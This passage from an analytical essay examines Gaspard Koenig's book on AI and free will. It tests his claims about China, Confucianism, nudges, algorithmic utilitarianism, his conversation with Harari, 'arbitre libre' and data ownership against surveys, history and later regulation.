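The German sample ends before the chapter on China, so Koenig's account here comes from his interview with Napreenko. He named none of the people he had met in Shanghai or Beijing, and Alibaba was the only company he connected with a story. The entrepreneurs seemed to him to have no taboos and to feel they were conquering the universe. They reminded him of France in the late nineteenth century, when people worked hard and expected tomorrow to be better, and they made Europe seem melancholy. In the book he notes that Chinese municipalities give young engineers a lot of money, which may have contributed to the optimism he saw.

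A group of French engineering students toured Shenzhen, Shanghai and Hangzhou at about the same time and also visited Alibaba, along with Tencent and Huawei. In *Navigating the fudge and breakthroughs of artificial intelligence in China* (2019), they give some idea of what impressed visitors, putting a year's smartphone payments at $36 trillion in China and $50 billion in the United States.

Koenig said that people in China find it perfectly normal for Alibaba's engineers to share data with the police if it helps catch criminals. In the West, he added, people value privacy and see the police as the bad guys. He gave no specific case and named no one. Sharing data is poor evidence that the engineers approve of it, because China's Cybersecurity Law has required internet companies to assist the police since 2017.

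Where Chinese companies had more freedom, they did not always cooperate with the state. *The Global Age of Algorithm* warns against confusing Sesame Credit, Alibaba's private scoring system, with the government's social credit pilots, and describes tension between regulators and the internet giants over whether the two systems would merge. China's central bank licensed a new company, Baihang, to do credit scoring nationally, and in September 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give it their customers' loan data. Koenig still told Napreenko in 2023 that China builds colossal monopolies and pools its information in a "data lake", although Chinese regulators had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market power.

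Koenig was as interested in the Europeans he met in China as in the Chinese. Some of these Europeans had come to think it "very cool" to have facial recognition cameras in schools, and praised personalised education. But in September 2019, the month his book appeared, China's education ministry promised to curb facial recognition in schools after an outcry over its use in classrooms. A Swedish school had also used the technology, to take attendance, and a few weeks earlier the country's data protection authority had fined the municipality that ran the school.

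### Confucius, the Stoics and the Protestants

The fifth chapter has headings on "the triumph of Confucius" in China, "Stoic suicide" in Europe and "the convulsions of Protestant morality" in the United States. According to von Ungern Sternberg's summary, China embraces technology whatever the loss of freedom, Europe loves freedom so much that its hostility to technology becomes suicidal, and the United States takes a middle way. Koenig's phrase "Stoic suicide" probably refers to the Stoic teaching that a wise person may choose death over a life without dignity, as Cato did when Caesar won the civil war. Israel has no heading, although Koenig's opening scene and last conversation come from there.

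Koenig told Napreenko that in a Confucian society like China's, virtue means fitting into society, so an algorithm that serves the group but somewhat disadvantages one member seems natural, even admirable. He traced Western thought back to Socrates, who he said taught people to think for themselves and opposed authority, whereas Confucius "never opposed authority" and advised kings on harmony. Koenig described the two men as contemporaries, but Confucius died about ten years before Socrates was born. The contrast is also too neat. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a disciple to stand up to a ruler rather than deceive him, and Socrates refused to escape from prison because he thought he had to obey the laws of Athens.

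Anne Cheng, who lectures on Chinese thought at the Collège de France, doubts that Confucius should be equated with China. Westerners see him as the founder of Chinese culture, and in China today he is exalted and even used politically. She asks whether it was always true to equate the two, and who had a motive for doing so.

Politics offers a simpler explanation. IRIS's *AI in China* (2019) recalls how troubled the Chinese were when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best players at Go, a game closely tied to China's history. In 2017 the government adopted a vast plan to develop AI. A state that has money and fears falling behind its rival can do this without being influenced by Confucianism.

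Surveys support Koenig more than the history of ideas does. The political scientist Genia Kostka questioned more than 2,000 Chinese internet users in 2018, and about 80% approved of social credit systems. In a later study, she and two colleagues found that acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between, which matches Koenig's order. People may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey, but caution alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

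The surveys don't show that Chinese people support social credit because of Confucius. In a Fortune newsletter, Chandler (2019) cites the Beijing-based journalist Simina Mistreanu, who argued that most Chinese people liked the idea because they expected new conveniences. *Discipline and Punish* (Raphael and Xi, 2019), a report from Hangzhou, opens with a scene outside a hospital that suggests another motive. An old woman climbed over a barrier, leaned on the bonnet of a passing car, then sat down on the road and argued with the frantic driver for an hour. People who expect strangers to cheat them have a practical reason to want scores for honesty, and Kostka's respondents likewise hoped for more trustworthy behaviour.

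Entrepreneurs are also poor guides to what their customers think. In March 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, and many reacted angrily online. The following year Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and won. In *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, a newsletter's introduction to Tao lists officials, scholars and entrepreneurs among the Chinese who have voiced concerns about AI. With so few interviews in China, Koenig had little chance of hearing from people like Guo. *america against china against america*, a jasmi.news account of a 2025 tour of Chinese technology centres, admits that a few weeks in a few places never give the whole picture.

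Regulation has since changed in ways that don't fit Koenig's order. China has required apps to let users switch off personalised recommendations since 2022, a rule in keeping with his book. In 2025 it added restrictions on facial recognition and compulsory labels for AI-generated content. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, partly to help European companies compete, which doesn't fit Koenig's description of Europe as a suicidal Stoic. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025 and told the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws. The US federal government now restrains AI companies less than China or the EU does, so on this measure the United States is at one end of the scale.

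Koenig's claims about the Chinese state itself are better supported. *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) describes a police technology conference in Beijing where robot dogs were on display and companies advertised AI that could strengthen policing. China's new rules give people some protection against Alibaba but very little against the police. That difference comes from one-party rule rather than Confucian heritage, which China shares with democratic Taiwan.

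Koenig told Napreenko that Europeans need China "as a counterexample", so that they can explain how and why not to follow it. He said Europe was not rushing in the same direction, but that its resistance was starting to weaken, citing France's approval of "smart cameras" for the 2024 Olympics. The French law allowed software to detect events such as crowd surges, but excluded facial recognition. Koenig also praised China for limiting children to an hour of TikTok a day, and he wanted France to ban social networks for under-16s. His details were slightly wrong, since TikTok doesn't operate in China and its sister app there, Douyin, limits children under 14 to forty minutes a day.

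Koenig studies China as a warning to Europe, which undermines his theory that Confucian thought explains why the Chinese embrace AI. If the theory is right, Europeans have little to fear from China's example, because they grew up in a Socratic tradition. The warning applies only if Europeans could make the same choices for the same ordinary reasons, such as convenience, safety and the fear of being left behind. Koenig's best evidence that they could is the Europeans he met in China, who had come to accept cameras in schools and, as far as he reports, were not influenced by Confucian thought.

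## How did the conversations shape the book's conclusions on free will and law?

The Europeans Koenig met in China had come to accept cameras in schools without anyone forcing them to. His third chapter, "The turnstile principle", describes how people give up control in this way. Later chapters cover what losing that control would do to institutions and how to prevent it. The German sample includes only the headings of these chapters, so this account relies on reviews and on what Koenig said afterwards.

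### From the laboratory to the turnstile

Koenig begins with scientists who doubt free will. According to von Ungern Sternberg, he describes how psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have undermined the idea, so that people seem like creatures whom others can and should steer. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1983, Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they became aware of wanting to. Electrical activity in the brain began to build up about a third of a second before that moment, as if the brain had already decided. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the build-up may instead be random fluctuation that happens to be high when people move on a whim.

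Economists have also shown that people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Many more workers save for a pension if their employer enrols them and lets them opt out. Koenig objects that companies now use AI to apply such nudges everywhere, and calls the result "the universal nudge". The average nudge is weaker than that phrase suggests. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges reported in academic journals changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, but those run by two large American "nudge units" changed it by only 1.4. Most of the units' nudges were letters or emails, though, while a recommendation algorithm can nudge people again whenever they open the app.

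Koenig seems to have drawn this part of the argument from his reading. He knew Harari's version before he left, and neither von Ungern Sternberg nor Enjalbert traces it to an interviewee.

Koenig uses the image of a turnstile to describe what happens next. In Enjalbert's summary, people pass through one turnstile after another, dazed by comfort and efficiency, and let algorithms choose whom to hire, how to judge a case and even whom to marry. Each step is worthwhile on its own, so people never reach an obvious point at which to refuse.

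A turnstile also turns only one way. That part of the image is more disputable, because people can and do delete apps, but skills do fade. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and the heavier users had declined more. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits Koenig's worry about lost judgement, which SKEMA Business School illustrates with the example of following a map.

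At the end of this process Koenig sees what the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze called the "dividual", a person split into sets of data, one for each system that uses them. A bank looks at his credit risk and a shop at his purchase history, but neither deals with the whole person who votes or stands trial. This idea also came from reading. In the 1990 essay where he used the word, Deleuze described a city imagined by his friend Félix Guattari, where residents raise barriers with an electronic card that may stop working on any given day. Koenig's turnstile worries him because it lets everyone through, whereas Deleuze's barrier can keep people out.

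### Who loses on the ladder?

Koenig thinks the algorithms are meant to benefit the group overall, even at an individual's expense. He illustrated this to Napreenko with the example of a ladder on which four people climb two rungs and the fifth drops two. He believes navigation apps treat drivers in the same way.

But people drive every day, whereas they climb Koenig's ladder only once. If the choice of who drops is random each morning, every driver has an 80% chance of gaining two rungs and a 20% chance of losing two, for an average gain of 1.2 rungs. Even a selfish driver would accept that. Koenig's objection is strongest when the same person keeps losing or when nobody has asked the drivers.

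The claim about navigation is also doubtful, and he gave Napreenko no source for it. In September 2019 Jane Macfarlane, a transport researcher at Berkeley, complained in *IEEE Spectrum* that the apps calculated the quickest route for each driver and so sent crowds of them down the same residential streets. If she was right, the apps weren't utilitarian enough, which is nearly the opposite of his claim.

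In her review, Von Ungern Sternberg asks whether Koenig is really objecting to utilitarianism rather than AI. (She is almost certainly Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a law professor at the University of Trier, whose institute for digital law published the review.) She accepts that utilitarian thinking underlies many AI applications, but she doesn't think AI is necessarily tied to it, because AI can also serve dictators and, she hopes, free people.

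By 2023 Koenig had come close to agreeing. He told Napreenko that technology is neutral and that only particular commercial uses of it carry an ideology. He cited *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that some communities settled down once they had farming tools and others did not. He also pointed out that societies had rejected human cloning. Yet in the same conversation he endorsed Thiel's remark that AI is communist, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality unless the remark refers only to how people use AI today.

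Those uses may not even be utilitarian. Koenig complained to Napreenko that a projector he had bought to watch films worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, and that Google bombarded him with suggestions once he had signed in. A company that recommends whatever keeps people watching is maximising its revenue rather than the total benefit to everyone concerned, and a utilitarian could object to that as strongly as Koenig does.

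### The institutions that would suffer

The fourth chapter predicts what would follow if free will disappeared. Its eight headings all follow the pattern "an art without artists", and Von Ungern Sternberg explains most of them. Science would lose interest in causes, because an algorithm that finds correlations needs no theory. The economy would have no market, because an algorithm would distribute resources. Algorithms would also neutralise prejudices and traditions. People might keep their rights but lose democracy, whose slow procedures Silicon Valley despises. Philosophy would have no subject and theology no God. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that Koenig considers even the United Nations obsolete, and drily suggests that AI may not be to blame for that.

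Few of these predictions can be traced to a conversation. Xiaowei Ding told Koenig that his software connects symptoms with images and does not address medical causes, but he was describing a limit of his product, not predicting the future of science. Blaise Agüera y Arcas probably influenced the pages about art, since he founded a Google programme for artists who work with AI, though neither review mentions him. The reviews do not link any interviewee to the predictions about markets, law or democracy.

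Koenig's prediction about theology is not based on meetings with believers. He told Napreenko that he had chosen not to engage with an American church of AI and had never met anyone who thought AI could serve as a god. He had noticed a milder habit of treating devices as if they had souls. He detests Amazon's wish that children say "please" to Alexa, its voice assistant.

The chapter's prediction of "a legal system without culprits" matters most for free will. In his introduction, Koenig notes that the US Supreme Court made free will the condition of the whole legal system. He is probably thinking of *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, had taken spent bomb casings from an air force range, believing the government had abandoned them. The Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

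Automated enforcement could make such questions pointless. If a car cannot exceed the speed limit, its driver neither breaks the law nor obeys it, and von Ungern Sternberg reports that Koenig fears this loss of respect for the law. Lawmakers can avoid this by leaving the driver in control. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that warns or slows a speeding driver, but the driver can override it.

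The *Morissette* case also suggests that the law may depend less on free will than Koenig fears. The judges wanted to know what the scrap dealer believed and intended, which didn't require knowing whether his intentions had causes.

### The conversation with Harari

Koenig ended his journey in Tel Aviv, where he spoke with Harari. Little of their conversation appears outside the book. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports Harari's remark that AI would have helped him discover his homosexuality sooner and spared him a good deal of torment, but the reviewer does not specify whether he said so in Tel Aviv. Harari had already made the point in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), where he recalls realising at 21 that he was gay, so Koenig may have read it there before hearing it from him.

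Koenig's answer is available only in the reviewer's words. In that account, algorithms eliminate chance, which people need to avoid repeating themselves, and the comfort of a recommendation replaces their own deliberation.

Harari's example is strong, and this reply does not answer it well. Nobody chooses a sexual orientation, so an algorithm that revealed it would take no choice away. It would have let the young Harari make other choices sooner, and a little unpredictability does not justify years of confusion. Koenig could more usefully have asked who else would find out, since a government or an advertiser might know before the teenager did. Harari raises that danger in *21 Lessons*, where the algorithm passes the information to a soft-drinks company.

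The two men also worry about different algorithms. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari says that people follow recommendations because they learn from experience that the algorithm chooses better, on average, than they do. He doesn't advocate the future he predicts, and thinks it a bad idea to let algorithms decide whom people marry or vote for. But the algorithm he describes serves its user well, while the one in Koenig's ladder example sacrifices its user's interests to the group's. An app that always put the driver first would solve Koenig's problem but make Harari's worse, because people would have even less reason to question its advice.

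### Turning free will round

Koenig's philosophical answer to Harari is to reverse *libre arbitre*, the French for free will, into *arbitre libre*, roughly "free arbiter". Enjalbert explains that Koenig finds the traditional idea too ambitious. In Koenig's view, a choice can have causes, but people should know what steers them and decide how far to let it. As he puts it, "We master the process that precedes the choice." For example, people can take a detour instead of the route an app suggests, or draw up the list of books on which a shop bases its recommendations.

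This is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if it has causes. Koenig quotes Leibniz in support and, according to Enjalbert, took inspiration from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett argued that the kind of free will worth wanting is the ability to foresee consequences, weigh reasons and correct oneself, which people could have even if every event had a cause.

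Dennett also distinguished being caused from being controlled. Nature shapes what people do but has no plans for them, while a manipulator does. The distinction would help Koenig explain why a company's algorithm might threaten someone's freedom when their genes and upbringing do not.

It is unclear whether Koenig interviewed Dennett. Koenig's route included Boston, and Dennett taught just outside the city at Tufts University, so a meeting would have been easy to arrange. But Enjalbert mentions Dennett only as an inspiration and leaves him out when listing prominent interviewees. The directory at the back of the book would settle the matter. Until someone checks it, it is best to assume that *arbitre libre* came from Koenig's reading.

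The idea faces an old objection. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people act freely when they want to have the desires they act on, and critics replied that someone could also manipulate which desires people want to have. A reader who has followed recommendations since childhood will draw up a list of favourite books from what the algorithm recommended. Koenig can answer that nobody starts from nothing, and that being able to revise the list is enough. This is reasonable, but it makes freedom a matter of degree, and some people will have much more of it than others.

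Enjalbert notes that *arbitre libre* takes time, money and skill. Koenig's own habits, which he described to Napreenko as "2.0 Stoicism", show how much effort is involved. He has turned off all notifications and switches off his phone while he writes in the morning. He doesn't use location tracking, so before going somewhere unfamiliar he studies the route on Google Maps and tries to memorise it. His model is Montaigne, who restrained his craving to tear open letters for the news. This is odd advice from someone who accuses Europe of Stoic suicide, and a delivery rider who gets jobs through an app could hardly follow it.

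Koenig told Napreenko that an educated elite will always exist, but that technology widens the gap between those who study and those whom algorithms manipulate from childhood.

### Owning one's data

Koenig's main legal proposal, a property right in personal data, predates the journey. In January 2018, with GenerationLibre's *Mes data sont à moi* (2018) ("My data are mine"), he proposed that Facebook users either keep their data and pay for access or sell the data to the company at a market price. The think tank took the idea from Jaron Lanier, the American computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality". The English version of the report, GenerationLibre (2018), adds that people could license or lease their data and use intermediaries to negotiate.

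GenerationLibre campaigned for the idea again in April 2019 with *Taxe GAFA Data une troisième voie numérique* (2019), which argued that users give their data in exchange for "free" services. Five days after Koenig's book came out, the think tank published a second report, *Aux data, citoyens !* (2019), which developed one model based on contracts and another based on ownership. Syntec Numérique, a trade association for digital companies, supported the publication, but GenerationLibre states in the report that the association did not adopt its conclusions. The interviews may have strengthened Koenig's belief in data property, but they did not give him the idea.

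Siddharth Suri had described a market where people already sell small contributions to AI for about two dollars an hour, with no power to bargain. His description should have given Koenig pause. Intermediaries might help, but there is little money to bargain over. Facebook's 2018 revenue came to about 25 dollars per user worldwide, so even if the company had paid out all of it, the average user would have received about two dollars a month.

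A data market relies on people to sell freely, but Koenig suspects that some voluntary acts are not free. People who now click "accept" without reading might click "sell" the same way, and the market would become another formality they go through without choosing freely.

Koenig adds two proposals to make the right usable. Portability would let people move their data between services, and user-set terms would let them decide where an algorithm may operate and on what principles. Portability was not new either, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had included a version of it since May 2018. The demand for user-set terms follows from *arbitre libre*. Neither review connects this demand with an interview.

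Koenig's sixth chapter, "Prime Directive" (a title taken from *Star Trek*), ends with a manifesto for Europe. Le Quotidien du Médecin describes the manifesto's aim as protecting the right to wander, to live on the margins and to disagree. It is probably the proposal that owes most to his travels, since it responds to his comparison of China, Europe and the United States.

Koenig acknowledged to Napreenko that his plans would reduce efficiency, though not competition. He said people must decide whether they value efficiency or freedom more.

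### What has become of the proposals

EU law still gives people rights over their data rather than ownership of it. In November 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested half of Koenig's bargain. It told European users to accept personalised advertising or pay about ten euros a month, but didn't offer to buy their data. Koenig had wanted to make the choice between paying and sharing data normal. The European Commission objected to Meta's version and fined the company 200 million euros in April 2025, because users who refused to let it combine their data had no equivalent free service with less personalised ads.

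The idea of letting users set their own terms has fared better. Since August 2023 the largest platforms have had to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting people set their privacy preferences once, in a browser, and having websites respect them automatically. The same package would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, which goes against the spirit of Koenig's book.

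His think tank, GenerationLibre, has kept its position. In its 2026 statement on data leaks, *Fuite de données l'échec du modèle réglementaire européen*, Grégory Lenne calls it a fiction that the state can protect the data of tens of millions of people by administrative means. He wants civil liability and insurance to give companies a financial reason to invest in security. That is sensible, but legislators could make careless companies pay without turning data into property.

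Koenig also told Napreenko that he had proposed a bill to ban social networks for under-16s, and that parents should at any rate decide until a child is 15. France passed a law requiring parental consent for under-15s in July 2023, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. In January 2026 the National Assembly voted for a bill to ban under-15s outright, which still needed the Senate's approval. Australia had introduced a ban for under-16s in December 2025. John Stuart Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty, so such a ban is less of a departure for a classical liberal than it may seem.

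By 2023, when he published *Humus*, a novel for which he had studied the soil, Koenig had turned much of his attention to ecology. In *Nature et liberté en 2050*, a lecture he gave in November 2024, he recalls promoting classical liberalism for about ten years before he came to see ecology as the major subject of the age. He still quotes Tocqueville on "a saving fear", but now he wants people to fear the loss of soil and wildlife. He mocks plans to pollinate flowers with tiny drones, including a robot bee from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when replanting hedges for the insects would be simpler. In his foreword to the lecture, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville notes that Koenig's ecology means questioning the right of property, at least in part. Koenig had once wanted to extend that right to everyone's data.
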